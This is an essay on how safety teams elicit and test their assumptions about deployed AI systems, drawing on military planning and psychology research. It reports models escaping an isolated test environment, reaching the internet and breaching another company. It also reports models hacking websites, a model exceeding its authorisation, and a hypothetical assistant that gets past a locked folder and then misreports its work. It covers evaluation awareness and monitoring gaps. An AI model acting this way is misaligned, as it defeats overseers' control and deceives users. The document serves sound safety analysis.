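# Eliciting safety teams' assumptions about how deployed AI systems will behave

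## What counts as an assumption about a deployed AI system

In AI safety, eliciting assumptions means getting the people responsible for a system's safety to state how they expect it to behave once customers use it. No set of tests covers everything that users will ask of a system, so the people who approve a release also rely on assumptions. They may assume, for example, that users will want roughly what they wanted from the last model, or that a monitoring program will catch the worst failures. They write down only some of these assumptions.

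Elicitation here means a deliberate procedure for getting people to state what they believe. (AI developers also use the word for getting a model to perform at its full ability.) Many of these procedures come from military planning, intelligence analysis, engineering and psychology.

### Safety teams and their decisions

The term "safety team" loosely covers the people who build and run tests, those who design safeguards, and the few senior staff who decide whether the results are good enough. At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, subject-matter experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out this procedure and commits the company to a new report every three to six months.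 The two decision-makers therefore depend heavily on what the drafters chose to write, and may never learn of an expectation that no drafter thought to mention. However, the company also collects internal feedback on weak methods and gaps in the analysis.

OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company, which recommends safeguards under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee the decisions. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The same month, TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a newspaper report that the company had broken up its preparedness team. OpenAI denied having disbanded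 it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as outside organisations that will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company.

Developers still do much of the testing themselves, both before and after release, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes. Before a release, the safety team has to say whether the model may move to the next stage and which safeguards it needs at each stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists three stages (research, use by employees, use by the public) and requires a safety review before a model advances. After a release, the team has to say what to watch for and what would justify restricting or withdrawing the system.

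### How a false belief survives testing

Suppose a team wants to know whether a model could break into a company's network. The team won't let the model attack a real company, so it tests the model on a smaller proxy task. If the model fails, the team concludes that the model is safe in this respect.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, showed that that conclusion depends on several assumptions. The team must have thought of every relevant way of doing harm. A model that fails the proxy must also be unable to do the real thing, even by a route no human would take. And the testers must have elicited the model's best performance. The test result looks the same whether or not these assumptions hold. For example, a model that lacks the skill gets the same score as one that has it but was prompted badly. If an assumption is false, the error is in the inference from the score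 to the conclusion, so running the same test again will not expose it.

The choice of tests can also hide a false belief, because people write tests for the failures they know about. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes the company's fixed tests as a way to measure known risks, and pairs them with monitoring and adversarial audits. The format of a test matters as much as its subject. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes Anthropic's observation that people extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model may handle the first message well but the fifth badly. A team that tests with single questions has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that these represent what users do.

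Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use, and found that all six succeeded less often in the tests. This is the reverse of the usual worry, that models behave better when watched. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did, and the correct purpose and a wrong one moved its success rate in opposite directions. The results are fairly good news about these systems, but a team that had used the test scores to predict behaviour in use would still have been wrong, and could not have learned this from the scores alone.

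### The definition from military planning

The most useful definition of an assumption comes from outside AI research. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a five-step planning method that RAND, an American research institute, developed for the US Army. It defines an assumption as "an assertion about some characteristic of the future" that underlies what an organisation does or plans to do.

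Their definition of an assumption deliberately leaves out whether the assertion is true and how sure anybody is of it. One of their examples is the statement that the Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks. It looks like a fact, but they treat it as an assumption because somebody arrived at the number by indirect measurement. Similarly, "the model refuses requests for malware" looks like a fact when it is read off a table of test results, but it is a judgment when used to predict what the model will do for next month's users. A team can put it on the list without first arguing about whether it is correct.

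This definition is too broad, because it includes assumptions that every plan makes, such as that gravity will continue. Dewar and colleagues therefore added a test: an assumption is important if its negation would lead to significant changes in the organisation's operations or plans. To apply it, a planner supposes that the assumption is false and asks what the organisation would do differently. For example, the Army assumed it would fight alongside the forces of other nations and had spent a great deal of money and energy preparing for that. By this test the assumption was unimportant, because the Army would operate in the same way if it had to fight an engagement alone. The assumption that American long-range weapons would be effective was important, because the Army's concept of future warfare would have serious problems if it were false.

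An assumption is "load-bearing" if the decision based on it would be different if the assumption were false. This term is clearer than "important", which is awkward here, as the example shows.

An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible event or condition would make it false within the period that matters. The definition needs a period because, as Dewar and colleagues observe, every assumption is vulnerable if one waits long enough. A developer that publishes a new risk assessment every three to six months could reasonably use that interval. A team gains little by worrying about an assumption that is hardly vulnerable, even if it is heavily load-bearing.

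The negation test can also be applied to AI, because it needs only a decision and a belief that the decision relies on, and a decision to release a system involves both. The Army's situation was different in other ways. Its planners were looking 15 to 30 years ahead, and the RAND researchers cared mainly about things that the Army had little or no power to change. An AI developer trains its own model and can retrain it, so the behaviour it is trying to predict is partly its own doing. But its control over that behaviour is limited. Barnett and Thiergart point out that developers have to test a system to find out what it can do, and that even testing sometimes fails to reveal this.

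### Assumptions as premises

Philosophers who study informal logic, the analysis of arguments in everyday language, define assumptions similarly. *Talking About the Assumption in the Room* (Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues, 2025), an interview study of 22 machine-learning practitioners, uses their account. An argument has premises, or reasons, and a target, the conclusion that the premises count for or against. An assumption is a premise that somebody adopts to reach a target. "The assistant asks before it deletes anything" becomes an assumption only when a team uses it to support a conclusion such as "the assistant is safe to release".

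If a premise is false, the conclusion loses some of its support but may still hold. Logicians count every premise as an assumption, whereas planners using the negation test count only those that would change what the organisation does if they were false.

The account from logic adds two points. First, people make arguments by acting as well as by writing. Mothilal and colleagues describe a developer who omits certain texts from a model's training data and carries on, leaving a safety expert in the same organisation to work out what reasoning the omission implies. Second, the assumptions people used can differ from those their argument needs. A person may be able to report a premise she used, but if her conclusion depends on one that never crossed her mind, somebody else has to infer it from the argument.

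Together, the two accounts give a definition that suits AI safety. An assumption is a claim, stated or unstated, that a safety decision relies on about how the system, its users or its safeguards will behave.

### Stated and unstated assumptions

Dewar and colleagues divide stated assumptions into those imposed from above ("assume that NATO will still exist in 15 years") and those the planners choose themselves. Unstated assumptions may be unrecognised, meaning nobody has noticed them, or suppressed, meaning people know of them but keep quiet. Dewar and colleagues' example of a suppressed assumption is that there would still be a separate Army in 15 years, which is uncomfortable for Army planners to question in writing. A safety team might similarly suppress the assumption that the company will keep paying for the people who read incident reports.

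The RAND researchers thought that unstated assumptions were the hardest to identify and defend, but also the most likely to be worth the effort. Their own case offers some support for this. From the documents behind the Army's concept and talks with its developers, they compiled 23 assumptions, 15 stated and eight unstated. They printed nine as examples, and later judged that only the unstated ones among those nine were arguably important. This is weak evidence about AI companies, because the researchers had invented the method themselves and applied it to a military plan, but it is a good reason to look for assumptions beyond those listed in a release document.

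### Beliefs about models, users, tests and safeguards

Assumptions about a deployed AI system can concern its safeguards as well as the model, though people asked for their assumptions tend to think of the model. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes four claims that Apollo Research will assess at OpenAI: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not draw out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during use inside the company, and that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. The last claim is as much about a safeguard as about a model, and it could be false even if the other three were true.

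In the summer of 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and breached another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had wrongly believed that the isolation would hold, and has since concluded that it should not rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models. Beliefs about users are perhaps the easiest to overlook, because release documents mostly mention users as the people the product is for. But any belief about what users will ask for, how long they will persist or whether they will complain is a prediction.

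A safety team can write such beliefs down in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its premises are assumptions in the sense just defined, and a reviewer can challenge them one at a time. Barnett and Thiergart argue that regulators should require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests.

Once a team has attached probabilities to its assumptions, the next concern is calibration, or how closely its stated confidence matches how often the assumptions prove true. If a well-calibrated team gives each of fifty predictions an 80 per cent chance, about forty come true.

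### An invented release

Suppose a company is about to release an assistant that can use tools to read and send email, edit files and run small programs on a customer's computer. It replaces an earlier model that did the same work less well. The safety team has finished its tests and recommends releasing the assistant to all customers at once. For the first month, the company will depend on customers' reports to learn of serious failures, and will withdraw the assistant if customers report a bad one. The recommendation relies on five assumptions.

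- A1: Requests will resemble those that customers sent to the previous model.
- A2: The model behaves in use as it did in the tests.
- A3: Its faults are those of the last model, at similar rates.
- A4: When something blocks its way, it stops and says so.
- A5: Users report serious failures within a day.

The first assumption to test is A4. If it is false, the assistant might meet a folder it has no permission to open, find another way in, and tell the customer only that the job is done. Would the team still recommend a release to everybody? OpenAI faced a decision of this kind in 2026. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the company withheld a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what work it had done. So behaviour close to A4 was load-bearing for at least one developer's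 release decision.

The same case suggests how A4 could fail. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", and the withheld model was less lazy than its predecessors. If that trade-off is general, a company that trains its next assistant to try harder when it meets obstacles may also make A4 less likely to hold.

A literal negation of A5 is useless, because a report that arrives after 25 hours would make A5 false without changing the team's plan. The team has to choose a failure that could really happen and would matter. For example, the assistant might delete files that customers open only once a quarter, and the first complaint might come after two months. The month of watching for reports would then pass without an alarm while every customer was exposed. A team that expected this would start with a small group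 of customers or pay people to inspect a sample of the assistant's work, so A5 is load-bearing.

This plan, at least, depends on it. OpenAI says it now monitors its frontier models across most settings, inside and outside the company. If the invented company did the same, slow complaints would matter much less, and the decision would depend instead on the assumption that the monitors detect when the assistant deletes the wrong files.

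## Theories of mental models and the limits of self-report

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how a system works, which she uses to predict what it will do. A safety engineer who expects an assistant to stop at a locked folder is using a mental model, whether or not she notices. How much a team can learn by asking her depends on what her mental model contains and how much of it she can put into words. Psychologists have studied both since the 1940s, though mostly with students and machine operators.

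### The small-scale model

The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, proposed that thinking works rather like Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine built from pulleys and levers. The machine combines oscillations in the way that tides do, so it can be used to predict the height of the water even though it looks nothing like the sea. Craik thought that people predict events by translating them into symbols, reasoning from those symbols to others, and translating the result back into a claim about the world. Someone with a "small-scale model" of reality in her head can try out several actions before taking any of them.

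If this is right, an engineer can answer questions she has never considered. If a colleague asks what the assistant in the invented release will do about a folder it has no permission to open, she can run her mental model and report the result, although she may have had no belief about such folders until then. Craik also pointed out that any working model is an analogy and must break down somewhere because it differs from the process it imitates. The engineer will probably sound just as sure of her answers in the cases where her model breaks down.

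Craik offered all this as a hypothesis, and admitted that the physiological evidence was scanty.

### Reasoning over possibilities

*Mental models and human reasoning* (Johnson-Laird, 2010) describes a more precise theory, which experimenters have tested. People who hear a description imagine the possibilities that fit it and build one mental model for each. They accept a conclusion as necessary if it holds in all the models.

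People have trouble reasoning with more than three mental models at once. Princeton students drew the right conclusion about 75 per cent of the time when a problem allowed two possibilities, but less than 30 per cent of the time when it allowed five. Members of the public did far worse on both kinds of problem. The most common answers fitted only one of the possibilities.

A mental model also tends to represent what is true and leave out what is false. Johnson-Laird illustrates this with a puzzle in which exactly one of three statements about a hand of cards is true:

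- There is a king or an ace, or both.
- There is a queen or an ace, or both.
- There is a jack or a ten, or both.

Participants in one experiment were told that only one of three statements about a hand of cards was true, and were asked whether the hand could contain an ace. 95 per cent said yes. The correct answer is no, because an ace would make both of the first two statements true. People picture the hands that make the first statement true, see an ace in some of them, and forget that if the first statement is true, the second must be false.

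On this theory, the engineer thinking about the locked folder will probably imagine only one run of the assistant, the most ordinary one. Johnson-Laird illustrates the same failure with the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open. More than 180 people drowned. The crew's mental model had the doors closed, and they did not consider any other possibility.

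People can overcome this by looking for a counterexample, but they tend to look only when a conclusion seems odd. Participants in another experiment learned that all the Frenchmen in a restaurant were gourmets and that some of the gourmets were wine-drinkers. Most concluded that some of the Frenchmen drank wine, which does not follow. When the experimenters replaced "wine-drinkers" with "Italians", hardly anybody concluded that some of the Frenchmen were Italians, although the logic was the same. These experiments used puzzles, so we can't infer anything about AI companies from the percentages. But if safety staff reason in a similar way, they will be least likely to check plausible assumptions, such as "Users report serious failures within a day" (A5 in the invented release).

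### Models of particular systems

In 1983 the psychologists Dedre Gentner and Albert Stevens edited *Mental Models*, a collection of studies on how people understand electricity, heat, motion and other physical systems. The studies focused more on what people know about a particular domain than on reasoning in general. For example, Dedre Gentner and Donald Gentner compared people who thought of electric current as flowing water with people who thought of it as a moving crowd. The water analogy helped with questions about combinations of batteries, and the crowd analogy helped with questions about combinations of resistors.

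Two engineers may mispredict an AI assistant's behavior in different ways because they started from different analogies. One who thinks of the assistant as a conscientious junior colleague will expect it to ask about a locked folder, while one who thinks of it as a search procedure that tries routes until one works will expect it to get in. Neither is likely to mention the analogy unless asked what the system reminds them of.

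Another chapter, by Johan de Kleer and John Seely Brown, is about unstated assumptions in descriptions of a system's parts. Someone who says that current flows when a switch is closed assumes that the rest of the circuit is complete. Similarly, an engineer who says that a monitor blocks harmful actions assumes that every harmful action passes through it.

In *Some Observations on Mental Models*, another chapter of the collection, Donald Norman is more pessimistic about what people know. He watched people think aloud as they did arithmetic on calculators, and questioned them afterwards. Although all were reasonably experienced with the machines, they confused the features of one calculator with those of another, and pressed the clear key several times even on machines that didn't need clearing. One woman wrote down partial results instead of storing them because she was afraid of wiping the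 memory by mistake. From these and other observations, Norman concluded that mental models are incomplete and unstable, that people have only a limited ability to run them, and that they mix up similar devices.

This predicts that the engineer's picture of the new assistant will contain much of the old one. A3, the assumption that the new model has the last model's faults at similar rates, is what one would expect if she has blurred the two. It also predicts that she may give a different answer next month. Jay Forrester, the founder of system dynamics, wrote in a passage quoted in *Mental Models Concepts* that a person's mental model changes even during a single conversation.

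The calculator study was small and informal. Its most useful detail for elicitation is that users pressed extra keys, which showed a doubt they might not have mentioned if nobody had watched them. Similarly, a safety team that keeps a manual approval step its own tests suggest is unnecessary may not entirely believe those tests.

### Where the theories disagree

These accounts differ about whether a mental model exists when nobody is using it. For Johnson-Laird, people construct models to deal with the problem in front of them. In most of Gentner and Stevens's collection, a mental model is lasting knowledge. If the engineer has a lasting model, a good question retrieves an assumption she already held. If she builds the model on the spot, the question has produced the assumption, and different wording might have produced a different one. Both probably happen, and the answer alone won't show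 which occurred.

Craik and Johnson-Laird also differ about what a mental model is made of. According to *What are mental models?*, an introduction to the theory, Craik believed that human reasoning relied on verbal rules. Johnson-Laird argues that a model has the same structure as the thing it represents, so a model of objects on a table is laid out in space. He cites a brain-imaging study in which language areas were active while people read a problem, but not while they solved it. An engineer who explains her prediction may therefore be translating a nonverbal model into words, and may lose part of it.

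Rouse and Morris (1985), in *On Looking into the Black Box*, reviewed research on the mental models of people who control vehicles, industrial plants and air traffic. They warned that putting a spatial image into words can severely distort it. In one study, air traffic controllers had difficulty describing their "picture" of the traffic. In another, controllers thought about the separations between aircraft rather than their positions, so an interviewer who asked only about positions would have missed how they saw the task.

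Rouse and Morris complained that researchers used "mental model" so loosely that it meant little more than knowledge. They defined a mental model by its function, as whatever lets a person describe a system, explain it and predict its future states. They doubted that anybody could capture one completely, partly because researchers bring their own mental models to the study.

### Team mental models

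A team mental model is the part of their mental models that members of a team share. To measure it, some researchers choose the concepts that matter for a task and ask each member to rate how closely each pair is related. Ten concepts make 45 pairs. A program turns each person's ratings into a network, and the researchers calculate how similar the networks are. For a safety team, the concepts might include long conversations, refusals, monitor alerts and customer complaints. Other researchers use card sorting, concept maps or questionnaires.

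*The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) combined 231 correlations from 65 studies and estimated a correlation of about 0.38 between team cognition and team performance. This means that about 14 per cent of the variation in performance is associated with variation in team cognition. "Team cognition" here also included members' knowledge of who knows what, so the figure does not describe shared mental models alone. In a separate meta-analysis of 23 studies, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found that teams with more similar mental models tended to perform better, however the similarity was measured. Only measures that captured how members organised their knowledge also predicted how well they worked together.

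Team members can agree and still be wrong, so researchers measure accuracy by comparing members' networks with an expert's. Edwards and colleagues (2006) made this comparison for 83 pairs of people learning a complex computer game and found that accuracy predicted performance better than similarity did. In Lim and Klein's (2006) study of 71 military teams in Singapore, both similarity and accuracy predicted how highly assessors rated the teams.

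Both studies had an expert who already knew the right answer, but an AI safety team does not. Nobody can supply a reliable network for a model that no customer has used. The team can measure how much its members agree but not whether they are right, and they may agree only because they all read the same test report. If five engineers accept A2 (the model behaves in use as it did in the tests) for that reason, they provide one piece of evidence rather than five. Disagreement is more informative, because if two people expect the assistant to do different things in the same situation, at least one of them is wrong and the team has found something to test.

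### Reasons people cannot observe in themselves

Many elicitation questions begin with "why". *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argues that people often cannot observe what caused their own judgments, and that they answer such questions anyway.

In one of their studies, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer suggested that it had influenced their choice, nearly all denied it.

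In another study, 81 male students memorised pairs of words, some of which the researchers had chosen to bring particular answers to mind. Students who had learned "ocean–moon", for example, were more likely to name Tide when later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of target answers rose from 10 to 20 per cent. The students remembered nearly all the word pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the experimenter asked directly, about a third accepted that the pairs had probably had an effect.

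Nisbett and Wilson also drew on an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they got stuck, he walked past and casually set one cord swinging. They typically made a pendulum within 45 seconds by tying a weight to a cord. Fewer than a third reported his hint, even under persistent questioning. Some participants had first seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited that hint.

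Nisbett and Wilson thought that when people explain their judgments, they give a plausible theory of what would cause such a judgment in anybody, rather than reporting causes they have observed. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read an application for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants judged the applicant and then said how each detail had affected their judgment. Other people, who never saw the application, guessed how such details would affect their own judgment. The table gives the correlations.

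| Judgment of the applicant | Participants' reports and the real effects | Participants' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Participants described very accurately what influenced their judgments of intelligence, but so did outsiders who had not made any judgments. For the other three judgments, participants and outsiders gave similar accounts, and both were wrong.

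These results warrant caution. Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which people would be wrong, although they admitted that their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. Participants may also have been right that something else mattered more than the detail under study. Critics who reanalysed the job-application data found signs that people had some access to their reasons.

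The participants were mostly students, and a safety engineer has more training and more at stake. The closest comparison is with the clinical psychologists and stockbrokers in other researchers' studies, whose accounts of how they weighed the evidence partly matched the weights calculated from their decisions. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that these professionals were remembering rules they had learned in training. An engineer who says she judged the assistant safe because of its test scores may likewise be repeating the company's official criteria. Her account could be right, or an impressive demonstration could have swayed her.

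### When verbal reports are valid

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that researchers get bad reports when they ask for information that people never attended to. On their account, people can report what they are currently attending to, which is held in short-term memory, and some of what they attended to earlier, if they stored it and the question helps them retrieve it. When the information is missing, they infer an answer. Questions therefore work best when they concern one particular occasion and are asked during the task or immediately after it.

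Most of the studies in the earlier review did not meet these conditions. Some questions contained enough background for people to answer without consulting their memory. Others came too late, or asked people to compare themselves with participants they had never met in a different condition. Ericsson and Simon also read Maier's experiment differently. The people who forgot his hint were those who described the solution as arriving in a single step, while everyone who described more than one step remembered it.

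They also re-examined the one study they knew of that claimed to find a mismatch between people's actions and what they said at the time. Participants sorted cards into two piles and stated the rule they were using. When the experimenters rewarded correct sorting, participants put 71.8 per cent of the cards in the right pile but stated a suitable rule only 48.4 per cent of the time. Guessing could explain this gap, because a person guessing between two piles will be right half the time. If participants knew the answer on a share *p* of the trials and guessed on the rest, then *p* + (1 − *p*)/2 = 0.718, which makes *p* 43.6 per cent, slightly less than the share of trials on which they stated a suitable rule. In a replication by other researchers, participants put the card where they said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

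Russell Hurlburt's *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience* (1990) took this debate as typical of the polarised positions on introspection, but the two sides agree on a good deal. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to, what they plan and how they evaluate things, and Ericsson and Simon expected people to report these things well. So "What do you expect the assistant to do?" is a safer question than "Why do you expect that?"

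Ericsson and Simon make two points that complicate questioning safety staff. With practice, people stop attending to the intermediate steps of a task, so an expert may be able to report less than a novice. Asking people to explain a judgment can also change it. In one study they reviewed, clinical psychologists took two or three times as long when they had to explain themselves as when they worked silently, and seemed to weigh the evidence differently.

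They also observed that a question about what somebody would have done in other circumstances can never draw on a memory, because no such memory exists. Much of elicitation consists of questions about situations that have not happened. The engineer's answer about the locked folder is a prediction, and the way to check it is to have the assistant encounter a locked folder.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

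People also overestimate how well they understand the things they make predictions about. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). In their first study, 16 Yale graduate students rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood various devices. Their ratings fell after they wrote step-by-step explanations of some of the devices, such as a zip or a flush toilet, and fell further after they answered a question that required real understanding, such as how to pick a lock.

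The illusion varies with the kind of knowledge. Mills and Keil (2004) report in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* that adults judge their knowledge of facts, procedures and stories much more accurately than their ability to explain. Keil (2003) writes in *Folkscience* that people have skeletal expectations about how things work, fill in the details as they go, and rely on others to know the rest.

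By this reasoning, an engineer should judge fairly accurately whether she knows what customers asked the previous model to do, because that is a matter of fact. She is more likely to overestimate how well she understands what makes the new model stop when it is blocked. A facilitator could ask her to write down each step between the assistant's first failed attempt to open a folder and the moment the customer hears about it. She may find that she doesn't know what the assistant does after the second failed attempt.

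A fall in confidence may not mean much by itself. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found that trying to explain one phenomenon also exposes the illusion of understanding an unrelated one. If explaining how a zip works also lowers people's confidence that they understand toilets, a lower rating does not show that someone has discovered a particular gap. To find the gaps, the team can check the written explanation for missing steps.

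Do experts suffer from the illusion too? *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that we should take seriously the possibility that scientists do, but it argues from Keil's experiments with ordinary people. Safety engineers may be unusually aware that nobody can fully explain a large language model. They could still overrate their understanding of the ordinary software around it, such as the permissions and the logs. (Overconfidence about numerical estimates is a separate problem.)

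### Defending a choice one did not make

In an experiment published in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but for three of the 15 pairs he used a conjuring trick to hand over the other one. Participants detected no more than 26 per cent of the swaps, even counting those they reported noticing only afterwards. In the other cases they explained a choice they had not made, and some mentioned details, such as earrings, that appeared only in the photograph they had rejected. The researchers called this choice blindness.

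It also occurs with opinions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave people a survey about moral questions, then used a trick page to reverse the meaning of two statements they had answered. Sixty-nine per cent of participants missed at least one of the two reversals, and many argued for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

A safety engineer would surely notice if meeting minutes said she had opposed a release she had recommended. But she might not notice if they recorded her prediction that "users report serious failures within a day" as "within a week", and if asked why she believed the altered version, she might well give a reason. She should therefore write down her prediction before anybody summarises it.

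### Professed theory and theory in use

People's accounts of what they do can be as unreliable as their accounts of why they do it. In *Theory in Practice* (1974), Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who studied managers and other professionals, distinguished a person's espoused theory from her theory-in-use. Her espoused theory is the one she gives when asked how she would act in a certain situation. Her theory-in-use is the one that governs what she actually does. She may not know that the two differ, and an observer has to work out the theory-in-use from her behaviour.

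Argyris developed an exercise to reveal gaps between how people say they act and how they do act. A manager writes down a difficult conversation in one column and what he thought but did not say in another. A manager who says he welcomes criticism may find that he spent the conversation steering his colleague away from it. The evidence comes largely from seminars in which Argyris and Schön interpreted the cases themselves, so it shows that such gaps exist but not how common they are.

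Research on machine operators supports the distinction. Rouse and Morris describe operators of an industrial process whose explanations of what they would do differed from what they did. They suspected the operators were describing what they thought they ought to do.

A safety team's theory-in-use appears in its budget and its code. Suppose the team behind the invented release says it does not rely on customers to discover failures, but has assigned nobody to read the assistant's logs. Then it does rely on customers, and A5 is load-bearing. But conduct is ambiguous too. A team may read the logs because it doubts the model, or because a contract requires it. An observer who infers an assumption from what a team does should therefore ask the team about it.

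### Which assumptions to ask about

Asking people about an assumption works best when they have recently thought about it in words. An engineer who argued last week that the assistant would stop when blocked (A4) can say so, and can probably remember which test persuaded her. She will answer even better if asked about that particular argument, and interviewers have built techniques on this principle.

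Other assumptions have become so habitual that nobody notices them. For example, a team may assume, without ever discussing it, that customers will ask the new assistant for the same things as the old one (A1). If the team built its tests from last year's requests, it relied on A1, and anyone who looks at the tests can see that. Rouse and Morris expected mental models to be hardest to identify when people are unaware of using them and are also free to act as they like, because observers can then learn little from what people say or what the task requires. A senior employee's feeling, after months of working with an AI model, that it is trustworthy fits that description fairly well.

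People are most likely to form an answer on the spot, rather than recall one, when a question concerns a situation they have never considered or asks for the reasons behind a judgment they made long ago. The answer may still be useful. Even if the engineer first thinks about locked folders during an interview, the plan to release the assistant to everybody already depended on how it would behave when it encountered one. In that case, the team should record her answer as a new prediction and test it, but should not take it as evidence that somebody had considered the problem before recommending the release.

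## What documents and interviews reveal

An outsider can recover some of a safety team's assumptions from its published documents by asking what else would have to be true for the evidence in them to support their conclusions. Interviews can reveal some of what the documents omit, if people remember it and are willing to say it.

### Reconstructing assumptions from a risk report

The analyst starts with the conclusion that a decision relies on and finds the evidence for it. Next she supposes that all the evidence is accurate but the conclusion is false, and tries to explain how that could happen. Each explanation points to an assumption. She then checks whether the document states the assumption, and applies the negation test to see whether it is load-bearing.

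A short passage suited to this exercise, in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), covers the risk that individuals or small groups with limited resources will use Claude models to obtain known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic rated this risk "very low but not negligible" and summarized the protections on its more capable models. Classifiers check conversations in real time, and people attack the classifiers to find weaknesses, some of them for a bounty. Anthropic fixes the weaknesses it finds and vets users it exempts from the classifiers. It also searches for widely available universal jailbreaks (prompts that reliably get a model to ignore its restrictions) and guards against theft of the models.

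If all of this is accurate and somebody still gets serious help with a weapon from a Claude model, how might it have happened?

| Assumption | Is it in the summary? | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The classifiers cover every route by which people reach the model | No | Nobody thought of one of the routes as a way in |
| Anthropic has vetted everyone who has unfiltered access | Partly | It vetted only those it exempted on purpose |
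| People who attack the classifiers for a bounty are as capable as a real attacker | No | A real attacker spends longer, or keeps a successful method secret |
| Models with weaker protections know too little to help | Partly | Testers did not get the models' best performance |

The body of the report covers jailbreaks and access controls at greater length, so a full reconstruction would check each assumption against it. The safeguard clearly depends on the first assumption, because a classifier can't block a conversation it never checks.

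The first assumption was also false. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August that the classifiers had not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people, often poorly vetted by outside vendors, had access to these platforms, which produced around 133 million exchanges. An internal setting had switched off both blocking and logging, so nobody received a warning. Anthropic later used a model to search the transcripts. Its staff read the 62 high-risk conversations that came neither from its own teams nor from deliberate red-teaming, and found no clear misuse. But Anthropic acknowledged that its February report had not considered these platforms, and revised its rating of the risk at the time of that report from very low to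 low.

Hindsight makes this look easier than it was. In February an outsider could have written down the first assumption in the table but could not have known that the feedback platforms were an exception, though somebody who ran those platforms might have known at once. The reconstruction would have been useful mainly because it would have led her to ask the staff which systems anyone can use to send this model a message, and whether the classifiers run on each of them. An analyst can produce dozens of assumptions from a page like this, most of them probably true, and nobody seems to have measured how many are false.

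Corrections are also worth reading because they often concern something that an earlier version let readers assume. In April 2026 Anthropic amended a risk report to clarify that red-teamers had attacked only one key component of a monitoring system. Readers of the earlier version could reasonably have believed that the full system had been tested. METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can compare an outside reviewer's judgments in the same way.

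Developers sometimes say which of their assumptions matter most to their argument. In its August report, Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which roughly means that they could not do much harm without leaving traces. Anthropic notes that many of its other claims fail if this one is false, as thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*. thezvi doubts that the company would notice the traces. In one evaluation, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old records.

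thezvi also rejects Anthropic's claim that its list of eight pathways to catastrophe is sufficient. A team that has thought of eight dangers and prepared for each has learned little about how it would cope with a ninth.

### Barnett and Thiergart's ten assumptions

An analyst can also reconstruct the assumptions behind a class of arguments. Barnett and Thiergart did this for the argument that a model is safe because it failed tests of dangerous capabilities. For an existing model, they list the three assumptions behind the network test described earlier: the evaluators have thought of every relevant way the model could do harm, a model that fails the proxy task would also fail the real one, and the evaluators have drawn out the model's full capabilities.

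Developers also use tests to forecast whether a future model will be dangerous. They look for precursor capabilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. This requires seven assumptions:

1. The evaluators have considered every relevant way in which the next models could cause harm.
2. The proxy tasks are a good measure of the precursor capabilities.
3. No model can gain the dangerous capabilities without first having the precursors.
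4. The evaluators have drawn out the precursor capabilities in full.
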